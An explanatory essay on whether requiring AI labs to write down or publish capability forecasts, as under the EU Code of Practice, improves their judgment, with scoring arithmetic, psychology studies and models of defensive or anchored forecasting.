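# Whether requiring AI labs to publish capability forecasts improves their judgment

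## What a capability forecast is and what the rules now ask of labs

A capability forecast predicts, with a date or probabilities, when an AI developer's models will reach a defined capability, such as carrying out a damaging cyberattack without human help. Any company that plans its budgets and computing power years ahead must have some view on this. Regulators and researchers have proposed requiring the companies building the most advanced AI ("labs") to share that view with outsiders in writing. A European Union code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed already contains a version of this requirement.

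People disagree about whether the requirement improves a lab's judgment. Supporters expect people to think harder about a date if they must write it down and defend it. Sceptics expect labs to publish dates that lawyers have softened, that stay too close to last year's figure, or that commit the company to nothing.

Much depends on how the lab writes the forecast. Imagine a lab in August 2025 that worries about hacking. It might write:

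> We expect the cyber capabilities of our models to keep advancing, and they could reach concerning levels in the coming years.

Or it might write:

> We estimate a 70% chance that by 31 December 2026 we will have a model that solves at least half of a fixed set of 40 hacking challenges, each of which takes a median human expert about eight hours. An outside evaluator holds the set and will test our most capable model, released or not, with its safety restrictions off.

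Both example forecasts are invented, though the threshold in the longer one is adapted from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI companies from a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Nothing that happens in 2026 could prove the short forecast wrong, because "could", "concerning" and "the coming years" are compatible with any outcome. The long forecast has a threshold, a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which set out in advance how to decide whether the forecast came true.

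The resolution criteria matter more than they seem to, because how a forecast resolves depends on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities (called "elicitation"), which version they test, and whether unreleased models count. A lab that left these points open could argue afterwards for whichever answer suited it.

Some capabilities are also hard to test conclusively. METR's example includes a risk level for models that would help non-experts build biological or chemical weapons. To illustrate what reaching that level looks like, METR cites Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers took precautions because the models *may* have reached an equivalent level. If one of those companies had forecast when its models would reach that level, it would have been hard to tell whether the forecast was right.

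### Three things "better judgment" can mean

The claim that forecasting improves a lab's judgment runs together three different improvements.

Forecasting may make a lab's private beliefs more accurate. Here, a lab's beliefs are what the people in charge would say in a closed meeting. Before forecasting, they might have guessed that a capability would arrive in 2029, and afterward, 2027. If it arrives in 2027, the exercise left them better informed, regardless of what the company published.

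The lab's published statements may become more honest, meaning closer to what it privately believes, without becoming more accurate. A lab that sincerely expects a capability in 2029 and publishes that date is honest even if the date is wrong. A lab may also expect the capability in 2027, with good reason, but publish only "the coming years".

Or the lab may make better decisions. METR's example shows why a regulator presumably cares most about this improvement. Before the example's imaginary developer develops a model that passes the hacking threshold, it must have security strong enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model. That security takes time to build, so a lab that sees the threshold coming can start early. But an accurate, candid forecast changes nothing if nobody with a budget acts on it, and a lab could build the security early out of general caution, without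 a forecast.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, if people in an experiment give more accurate estimates when they expect to explain themselves, that is evidence about private belief, but it doesn't show what a company would publish after legal review.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The accuracy of a single probabilistic forecast is hard to measure. If the lab says 70% and the model fails the test on 31 December, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, since it allowed a 30% chance of failure.

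One remedy is to look at many forecasts together and check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them occur. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

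The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The score rewards both calibration and telling likely events from unlikely ones. The last column of the table gives the average score for events whose true chance is 70%.

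| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average when the true chance is 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% gets the best average score by saying 70%, and the same holds for any other probability. If the forecaster believes the chance is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. So a forecaster who cares only about the Brier score does best by stating an honest belief. A lab also cares about investors, rivals and regulators, so the score no longer guarantees that honesty is its best option.

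A lab may also make too few forecasts for a regulator to judge its calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated lab makes four forecasts a year, each at 70%. If the four events are independent, there is about a 35% chance that two or fewer of them happen. A regulator who saw two hits out of four could not tell this lab from one whose 70% forecasts come true only half the time. Telling them apart would take years of forecasts, or forecasts on many smaller questions.

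Unlike weather forecasters, labs also partly control the event they predict. A company that predicts a dangerous capability for next spring may postpone the training run because of the prediction, making the forecast wrong for a good reason. Fair scoring would have to allow for this, perhaps by having labs make their forecasts conditional on a stated amount of computing power.

### The EU Code's forecasting duty

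The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Because the Act gives little detail on how to comply, independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The chairs of the working groups for its safety and security chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules.

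The forecasting duty is in Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), of that chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text. Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it assesses the risks of its models and decides whether those risks are acceptable. In the framework, the signatory must estimate when it can reasonably foresee having a model in a higher systemic risk tier than any of its current models has reached.

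A systemic risk tier is a level of risk that the company defines mainly by measurable model capabilities. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so there is always a next one to forecast. Companies may use other criteria for some risks, but tiers are compulsory for four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
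- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

A signatory therefore owes at least four timelines.

Such a timeline predicts when the company will *have* a model above the next tier, which on its face includes a model it never releases. The company also defines the tiers, so it chooses the event to forecast as well as the date. If it sets the next tier far above the last, it can truthfully report a distant date while its models gain a great deal of dangerous ability before then.

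Under the Code, the estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", but neither is compulsory. A range such as "12 to 24 months" with no probability attached has no Brier score, because it doesn't show how likely the company thought a later arrival was, such as in month 30. The estimates may also draw on surveys and on forecasts that several companies produce together. Companies must justify their estimates and explain the underlying assumptions and uncertainties.

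Other parts of the chapter provide information for the estimate or depend on it. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must use "best efforts" to gather information relevant to the timelines while they monitor models already on the market. In their separate report on each model, they describe in general terms how they intend to develop it over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ in capability. The security goal in Measure 6.1 must account for expected capabilities as well as current ones. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable must take appropriate measures before it proceeds. This is the closest the Code comes to tying the forecast to a decision, because a lab that forecasts an early date is also recording a reason it may have to act.

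Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must reassess the framework containing its estimates every 12 months from the release of a model, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. It must keep the contents up to date and log how and why each version differs from the last, so a timeline's move from 2028 to 2027 should appear in the log. The measure does not require the signatory to compare its old estimates with what happened. The chapter mentions the accuracy of past assessments only as one example of something to consider when setting a safety margin.

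A forecast also does not bind the company that makes it. Under a recital (part of the preamble, which guides how to read the rest), the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, will treat information about future developments and business activities as subject to change. Under this text, a signatory that gave no timeline would be failing to adhere to the Code, while one that gave a reasoned timeline and missed it by two years would not. This protects honest mistakes but also removes most of the penalty for careless ones.

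### What a completed forecast could look like

METR wrote its example framework from the standpoint of an imaginary developer, mainly to fit the Code. The framework turns the duty into a form that a company would fill in once for each risk. The entries in the right-hand column below are invented to match the hacking forecast above.

| Blank in METR's template | Invented entry, August 2025 |
| --- | --- |
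| Probability of exceeding the current highest tier within a stated number of months | 70% within 16 months |
| 10th percentile | 5 months |
| 50th percentile | 12 months |
| 90th percentile | 26 months |
| Justification | Each recent model has solved longer hacking tasks than the one before |
| Underlying assumptions | New data centres open on schedule |
| Uncertainty factors | Test challenges may be easier than attacks on defended networks |

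The 10th percentile is the date by which the company gives the crossing a 10% chance of having happened, and the other percentiles work the same way. Forecasts in this form can be checked. If a company's percentiles are well calibrated, about eight in ten crossings will fall between its 10th and 90th percentiles. Each percentile also converts into a yes-or-no forecast (here, 50% by August 2026) that can be scored with a Brier score.

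The template goes further than the Code because it calls for probabilities, whereas a bare range would satisfy the Code. It has no line for resolution criteria or for the accuracy of the company's previous estimates. The resolution criteria would have to come from the definition of the tier, and METR concede that their sample definitions do not always explain how to measure a tier. The tier for harmful manipulation is blank. A model reaches the tier for automated AI research if it either completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. A forecaster would need to say which of these tests a model was likely to meet first.

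### Who reads the forecast, and what force the duty has

The European duty is mainly to write the forecast down and give it to a regulator, though people often describe it as a duty to publish. Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office gets the unredacted framework, including its timelines, within five business days of the company's final approval. Measure 10.2 calls for the company to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, and the measure does not list timelines among its required contents. A signatory could therefore give the AI Office a full probability distribution without publishing any dates.

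CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the chapter, arguing that such limited disclosure greatly reduces public scrutiny of the companies' safety practices. Unless companies choose to publish their forecasts, outside researchers cannot score them, and the AI Office is the only outsider able to keep a record of whose forecasts were right.

No company has to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance with the AI Act, and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the forecasting duty. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

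The Code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's point by point, and they may face more requests for information. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable in 2026 for new models and will become enforceable in 2027 for older ones, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) set out.

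Companies that take the easiest route to compliance must therefore make forecasts. According to CSET's summary of the relevant article, the Act itself requires companies to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. That list does not include capability forecasts. A company outside the Code could argue that it meets all four duties without ever estimating when a capability will arrive, though a point-by-point comparison with the Code would show that the forecasts were missing.

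### The United States

California and New York have both passed laws on advanced AI, and neither requires capability forecasts.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework covering ten topics, listed in the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These include the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company. Developers must explain how they would recognise a dangerous model, but need not say when they expect to have one. When Anthropic announced the framework it wrote to comply, it described its tiers, safeguards, security and incident response, and did not mention timelines.

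Neither California's rules nor the EU Code requires companies to publish a capability forecast, which is what most people have in mind when they argue about forecasting requirements. California requires companies to publish their frameworks on their websites and to describe and justify any redactions, but it doesn't require a forecast. The EU Code calls for one, though it requires little publication.

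California's SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A voluntary forecast would be subject to this rule. An honest forecast that turned out wrong should fall within the exception, but the company's lawyers would still want to review it before publication.

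New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows the Californian list closely and contains the same rule on misleading statements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fines run up to $1 million for a first breach and up to $3 million after that. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets a new state office consider additional reporting or publication requirements if these would help safety and transparency. The office could plausibly use that power to ask for forecasts without a new law.

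The publicly known federal arrangements concern the testing of particular models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and sets up a voluntary scheme. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer may ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", and may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, adds that the federal testing centre CAISI already has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release. Through these arrangements, officials can learn what a nearly finished model does a few weeks before the public, but labs are not asked to forecast what they will have built in two years.

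The detailed federal framework might ask labs for capability forecasts, but outsiders cannot check. The administration reportedly completed it in early August 2026 and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

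## The case that written forecasts sharpen a lab's judgment

Supporters of a forecasting duty argue that a lab can learn from a wrong prediction only if it can tell that the prediction was wrong, and loose wording often makes that impossible. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) call such statements "vague-verbiage" predictions in *Forecasting Tournaments*. Their example is the claim that, all else equal, an outcome "might happen" if a government follows some policy. All else never stays equal, and "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on context.

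AI companies also make vague forecasts. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, which calls for more openness from labs, quotes Google's warning that its Gemini models could reach a "critical capability level" for cybersecurity in the "next few months". Google gave no probability or end date, so nobody there would have had to explain a wrong forecast if Gemini had still been below that level eight months later.

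Forecasters often defend a clear miss by saying that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Suppose the invented lab's model solves 18 of the 40 hacking challenges by the end of 2026, when the forecast was for at least 20. The lab could say that the model nearly passed, or that it will pass by March. Both may be true, but a forecaster who always accepts such excuses has no reason to change methods. A 90% forecast that fails gets a Brier score of 0.81 however close the model came, and a long run of such scores is hard to excuse.

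Precise forecasts don't guarantee that people will admit mistakes. In an earlier study, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. Although the experts gave probabilities, those with the strongest need for definite answers were especially likely to resist admitting their errors. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that repeated public losses will wear down this resistance.

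### Disagreements and deadlines

Vague wording can also hide disagreement between colleagues. Two executives can both approve the sentence "our models could reach concerning levels" when one has 50% in mind and the other 20%. They would discover the difference if someone asked them for numbers.

Suppose in August 2025 the invented lab's leaders discuss whether they will have a model that can run a serious cyberattack unaided by December 2026. They first define this as breaking into a realistic, defended company network and copying a particular file, without human help, in at least half of the model's attempts. Then the heads of research and security each give a probability for every step, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

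| Step | Head of research | Head of security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next training run finishes by September 2026 | 85% | 85% |
| The new model can get into the network unaided | 80% | 80% |
| Once inside, it can find and copy the file | 90% | 40% |
| It succeeds in at least half of its attempts | 80% | 80% |
| All four (the product) | 49% | 22% |

They disagree about only one step, and they can investigate it now by placing the lab's current model in a test network and seeing how far it gets.

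The product of the steps' probabilities is probably too low, because it covers only one route to the capability. If the training run is delayed, engineers might still get an older model to pass the test by giving it better tools. A lab that splits a forecast into steps has to add the probability of such other routes, or the long list of conditions will make the event look less likely than it is.

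The leaders then compare the forecast with the staffing plan. The security team expects to finish hiring in early 2027 and to have strong protection against theft of the model by June 2027. Nobody considered when the model would become dangerous when setting that date, but the plan works only if the capability arrives after June. Even on the head of security's figure, there is more than a one-in-five chance that the lab will have the model at least six months before the protection. The leaders can hire sooner, prepare to delay the training run, or knowingly accept the risk. They don't need to settle their disagreement first, because both figures are too high for the current plan.

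This is the deadline argument for forecasting: a team can plan backward from a date, but not from "before our models become dangerous".

One case gives the argument mixed support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was predicting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would arrive by 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses labs' safety efforts, pointed out in Transformer that the company had no plan for reaching the security AGI would require by then. An outsider could spot this gap because Amodei had named a date in public, but naming it had not led the company to produce a matching plan. An executive's prediction may never reach the people who write budgets, so a forecast inside a formal safety framework might have more effect on planning.

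### Why a lab can't rely on its memory

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports an experiment in which students read a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups each read an additional final sentence that reported a different outcome as fact. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

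Students who didn't know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff made across this and similar tests, those told an outcome rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high.

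Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The wider literature supports a modest effect. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average effect of 0.39. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

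A lab looking back at its own forecasts is like the students in Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), *I Knew It Would Happen*. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, these students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao. The researchers later asked them, without warning, to recall their numbers. For events they believed had happened, 84% of the students asked three to six months after predicting mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had, as did 67% of those asked after about two weeks. For events they believed had not happened, the bias in recall was weak enough to be due to chance.

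Fischhoff and Beyth also explain how misremembering a forecast could stop people from learning. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance, is unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having said 50%. That person may conclude, "I more or less knew, but I wasn't ready", and resolve to prepare properly for 50% events. The next 30% event will surprise them just as much. A lab that made this mistake would try to act faster on strong warnings, when it needed to prepare for events that looked fairly unlikely.

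Making a prediction did not seem to help the students remember it with less bias. Others who had made no prediction, and had to reconstruct what they would have said, showed about the same bias. So a lab benefits only if it looks up its written forecast afterwards, which the EU Code does not require.

Looking up a written forecast corrects only part of hindsight bias. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* measured people's memory of their expectations separately from their ratings of how foreseeable or inevitable the outcome had been. Their memories shifted toward the outcome, while those ratings moved the other way. Executives who look up their 30% forecast may still misjudge whether it was reasonable at the time.

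Writing down the reasons for a forecast might help reduce hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's first experiment, knowing the outcome also changed which facts people thought important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after defeats. If a lab records which evidence seemed important before the outcome, reviewers can compare that record with their present view. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their past perspective might reduce it.

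### Writing down reasons against the forecast

Listing reasons may also improve the forecast itself, though which reasons people list seems to matter. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer to each question and stated the probability that it was right. They answered ten questions normally. Before answering another ten, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated each reason's strength.

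When the volunteers answered normally, they gave their answers an average probability of 72.0% of being right but got 62.9% right, an overconfidence of 9.1 points. When they gave reasons, the average probability was 69.7% and they got 66.9% right, so their overconfidence fell to 2.8 points. Their Brier score improved from 0.246, barely better than always saying 50%, to 0.209.

The volunteers might have improved just because they worked harder. To test this, the researchers had 200 more people choose an answer, write reasons, and then state the probability that the answer was right. One group wrote a reason supporting their answer, another wrote a reason contradicting it, and the third wrote one of each. The table compares each group's results with its own results on questions where it gave no reasons. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the share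 of answers that were right.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence, without and with reasons | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One supporting | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| One contradicting | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Writing supporting reasons made almost no difference to calibration, presumably because people think of those anyway. Only the group that wrote contradicting reasons had a statistically significant improvement. The group that wrote one of each improved by the same amount, but that result could more easily be chance. In that group, the reason against was often just a qualification of the reason for. Koriat and colleagues concluded that extra effort helps little unless people use it to look for reasons they might be wrong.

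If that holds for labs, the wording of the form matters a lot. A lab could give only supporting reasons in the justification that the EU Code requires. The "uncertainty factors" line in METR's template comes closer to asking for contrary reasons, but a more direct question would be, "What is the best reason to think this date is too late?" People find such questions hard. The researchers dropped 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group for writing only or mostly supporting reasons.

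It's not clear that the technique works for professionals predicting their own results. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) asked some lawyers to list reasons they might not achieve their stated goals for their cases, and their calibration did not improve. Labs are more like these lawyers than like students answering trivia, because they too are predicting the results of their own work and care how it turns out.

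### Benefits to the lab and benefits to everyone else

Most proposals for labs to disclose forecasts rest on a different argument, that the public needs the information. This could justify requiring disclosure even if the lab learned nothing from it. If a lab copies into its filing an estimate its executives already use, their judgment doesn't improve, but a cybersecurity agency now knows what they expect and can start preparing.

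*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess their models' risks throughout development, including before training where appropriate. Belfield suggests that before a major training run, companies could disclose the capability level they expect and whether the model will approach any risk threshold. They could also disclose the run's dates, its computing power and a description of its data. Police, schools, job-retraining services and outside testers could then prepare. Where publication would reveal too much to rivals or attackers, companies would tell only governments or other trusted bodies.

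The proposal includes a check that could also improve a lab's judgment. The amount of computing power and data used in training roughly indicates how capable a model will be. If a lab planned an enormous training run but predicted modest capabilities, officials could ask why, and answering might reveal an error in the lab's reasoning.

Belfield also argues that disclosure would add little work, because companies should already have these predictions to keep their earlier promises. That is a good answer to complaints about paperwork, but it weakens the claim that requiring disclosure would sharpen a lab's judgment, since a lab that has already made the forecast would mostly be informing outsiders.

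Other advocates also emphasise the benefit to outsiders. *Communicate your models of AI risk to policymakers*, a forum comment listing things AI companies should do, asks them to publish their capability forecasts to help policymakers prepare for AGI. Transformer calls for detailed projections of risk over the coming months and years, so that outside experts can judge whether companies are preparing and raise the alarm if they are not. *Declare and Justify* (2024) asks developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their safety tests, since those assumptions may not have had enough scrutiny. This comes closer to the argument about judgment, because a hidden assumption can mislead the developer as well as the regulator.

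In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), policy analyst Dean Ball and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that the public be told when a lab first observes a major new capability, as defined in the lab's own safety plan. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the lab. Because this requires no prediction, it would avoid vague or mistaken forecasts, but the public would get no warning before the capability existed.

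### What a private memo could do

A lab could get many of the benefits for its judgment without publishing anything. The volunteers who wrote contradicting reasons wrote them in a booklet for researchers, and the invented lab's executives discovered their disagreement in a meeting. Publication might hide that disagreement, because a company would normally publish one figure. The EU Code calls for the signatory's estimate, not the range of views among its staff. An internal memo could record both estimates, 49% and 22%, and the lab could later check whose reasoning was sound.

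A memo can also correct false memories, as long as it has a date and nobody can quietly edit it. It can set a deadline if it reaches the people who control hiring and budgets.

Outsiders matter more after a forecast turns out wrong, because a lab that keeps its forecasts private can decide not to look at them again, or accept its own excuse that the model almost passed. An outsider with a copy can insist that the lab compare the forecast with the result. The AI Office already receives signatories' timelines, and it could ask each signatory to explain its misses privately every year.

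Publishing forecasts more widely would put more pressure on the lab to protect its reputation, and some forecasters try hard to avoid that kind of pressure. Tetlock had to promise his 284 experts anonymity before they would cooperate. Supporters can see this as a sign that public scoring is a real incentive, but it also suggests that forecasters who can't stay anonymous will look for other ways to protect themselves.

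The argument for a legal duty is that some labs won't write forecasts voluntarily, because forecasting takes senior people's time and may produce an unwelcome date for when a capability will arrive. A duty would most improve the judgment of labs that don't yet forecast seriously. Labs that already forecast well would learn less, but their forecasts would be the most useful to everyone else.

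## The case that required forecasts become defensive, anchored or vague

Sceptics expect a lab to treat a required forecast as one more statement that could get it into trouble. Their main precedent is American intelligence agencies, which also make predictions for officials who can punish them. Tetlock and Mellers recount in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) that critics attacked the agencies for failing to connect the clues before 9/11, and then for the opposite error, reading too much into the clues about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

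An agency can respond to such criticism by changing how readily it warns. Two equally skilled analysts might watch authoritarian governments for signs of collapse. One warns on slight evidence, which catches 84% of the governments that will collapse but raises false alarms about half of the stable ones. The other waits for strong evidence, catches only 50%, and raises false alarms about 16%. (These figures are invented, but both pairs are consistent with the same skill.) Blame for a missed threat pushes an agency towards the first analyst's threshold, and blame for a false alarm pushes it back. Tetlock and Mellers call this a "beta-shift cycle", after the statistical term for a warning threshold. The agency keeps changing how readily it warns, but it gets no better at telling which governments will collapse.

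A lab could face blame for predicting a capability too late or too early. If it forecasts that its models will have dangerous hacking ability in 2029 and they have it in 2027, people will ask why the lab wasn't ready. If it forecasts 2027 and the ability doesn't appear by then, they may accuse it of scaremongering or of advertising its products. Careful analysis offers little protection, since people often judge a decision by how it turned out.

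### The cheapest date to publish

Suppose a lab has to publish a single date for when a capability will arrive. If the capability arrives early, the lab faces blame and hurried security work, a harm of *a* for each month. If it arrives late, the lab faces ridicule and has spent money too soon, a harm of *b* for each month.

Moving the published date one month later adds *a* to the lab's loss if the capability has already arrived by then, and subtracts *b* if it hasn't. If F is the lab's probability that it has arrived, the two expected effects balance when aF = b(1 − F), or F = b/(a + b). The lab therefore minimizes its expected loss by publishing the date by which it gives the capability a b/(a + b) chance of having arrived.

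The table shows this for a lab that expects to wait 12 months on average for the capability and thinks it has the same chance of arriving each month until it does (an exponential distribution). The last column gives the average wait readers would infer if they assumed the published date was the lab's 50th percentile.

| Which error costs the lab more | Percentile it publishes | Published date | Average wait readers infer |
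| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arriving early costs three times as much | 25th | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| Both cost the same | 50th | 8.3 months | 12 months |
| Arriving late costs three times as much | 75th | 16.6 months | 24 months |

The lab could defend any of these dates with the same evidence. Under the EU Code, a signatory states when it can "reasonably foresee" having the more dangerous model, but the Code doesn't specify how likely the model should be to arrive by then.

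The consequences of a wrong forecast can also change when the evidence doesn't. After a serious AI-assisted cyberattack, a lab that used to worry more about false alarms might start to worry more about surprises, and its forecast date could move from 16.6 months away to 3.5. Readers would probably think AI progress had sped up.

Publishing an early date can be reasonable. If being late with security is three times as bad as being early, the security team should plan for the 25th percentile. But if the lab presents that date as its best guess, readers can't separate its estimate of the risk from its view of which error is worse. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes the excuse this gives forecasters, who can say after a false alarm that they made the "right mistake" because underestimating the enemy would have been worse. Asking for several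 percentiles, as METR's template does, at least makes clear what each date is meant to represent.

An early date may also create work for the lab whether or not it proves right. Under the EU Code, a lab that expects an unacceptable risk soon must take measures before it proceeds. If each month earlier the lab sets its date adds a burden *k*, the best percentile for the lab to publish rises to (b + k)/(a + b). When *a* and *b* are equal and *k* is half as large, the lab moves from its 50th percentile to its 75th, or from 8.3 months to 16.6. If *k* is as large as *a*, the percentile reaches 100, and the lab does best to name the most distant date it can defend. This is awkward for regulators, because tying forecasts to action makes them useful but also gives labs a reason to distort them.

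### The cheapest probability to publish

Asking for a probability and scoring it doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose the lab believes the chance is p and reports r. It pays its Brier score plus a burden of c × r, because a higher reported probability brings more inspections or earlier spending. Its expected cost is:

(r − p)² + p(1 − p) + cr

This is lowest when 2(r − p) + c = 0, so the best report is r = p − c/2. A lab that believes 40% and faces a burden of 0.3 reports 25%. The understatement worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0225 but reduces the burden by 0.045.

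If a high probability attracts investors or recruits, the lab exaggerates instead. The table shows the effects of a burden and of an equally large gain from hype. Reports are limited to between 0% and 100%.

| What the lab believes | Report with a burden of 0.3 | Report with a hype gain of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0% | 25% |
| 40% | 25% | 55% |
| 70% | 55% | 85% |
| 90% | 75% | 100% |

A reader who knew the size of the burden could recover the belief behind most of these reports by adding 15 points, but a report of 0% could reflect any belief up to 15%. A burden can therefore erase warnings about unlikely events, including the most harmful ones.

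A regulator can reduce the distortion by increasing the penalty for inaccuracy. If the penalty is *w* times the lab's Brier score, the understatement falls to c/(2w). But the EU Code doesn't require anyone to score the estimates, so *w* may be close to zero, in which case even a slight burden would push the report towards 0%. The lab would then be limited by its duty to justify its estimate to the AI Office, which could reject an absurd figure but would struggle to object to 25%.

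Outsiders would also take a long time to prove that a lab was publishing forecasts it didn't believe. Suppose a lab repeatedly reports a 25% chance when it believes, correctly, that the chance is 40%. To have an 80% chance of catching that lab, with a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest one, a regulator would need the outcomes of about 55 independent forecasts. At four forecasts a year, that would take around 14 years.

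### Staying close to the last forecast

A lab may also be slow to change a figure it has already published. One way to model this anchoring is to treat each new forecast as a weighted average of the last forecast and the lab's current belief. Suppose a lab has published a date 24 months away, but after seeing the results of a training run it believes 8 months is more likely. If it gives the old figure a weight of 0.6, it publishes 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 8 = 17.6 months.

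The table shows how this lab revises the forecast each month while learning nothing new after January. All dates are in months from 1 January.

| Month | Lab's belief | Published forecast | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December | 24 | 24 | |
| January | 8 | 17.6 | 6.4 earlier |
| February | 8 | 13.8 | 3.8 earlier |
| March | 8 | 11.5 | 2.3 earlier |

With annual revisions, the lab would expect to have the capability before its next scheduled forecast. The EU Code does call for an earlier reassessment in some cases, such as when a model is likely to develop "materially changed capabilities", in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. But the lab would normally be the first to know that this had happened.

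Anchoring can be detected in published forecasts because it makes revisions predictable. In the table, each revision is 60% of the one before, so anyone who saw January's could predict February's. A good forecast already reflects everything the forecaster knows, so only news should change it, and nobody can predict news from the last revision. Nordhaus (1987) turned this into a test in *Forecasting Efficiency* by checking whether revisions are correlated with earlier ones. The correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, meaning that upward revisions tended to follow upward revisions and downward ones to follow downward ones.

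This is good evidence that professional forecasts often move too slowly. It doesn't show whether the forecasters were slow to change their minds or only slow to revise what they published, and that difference matters a great deal for a lab.

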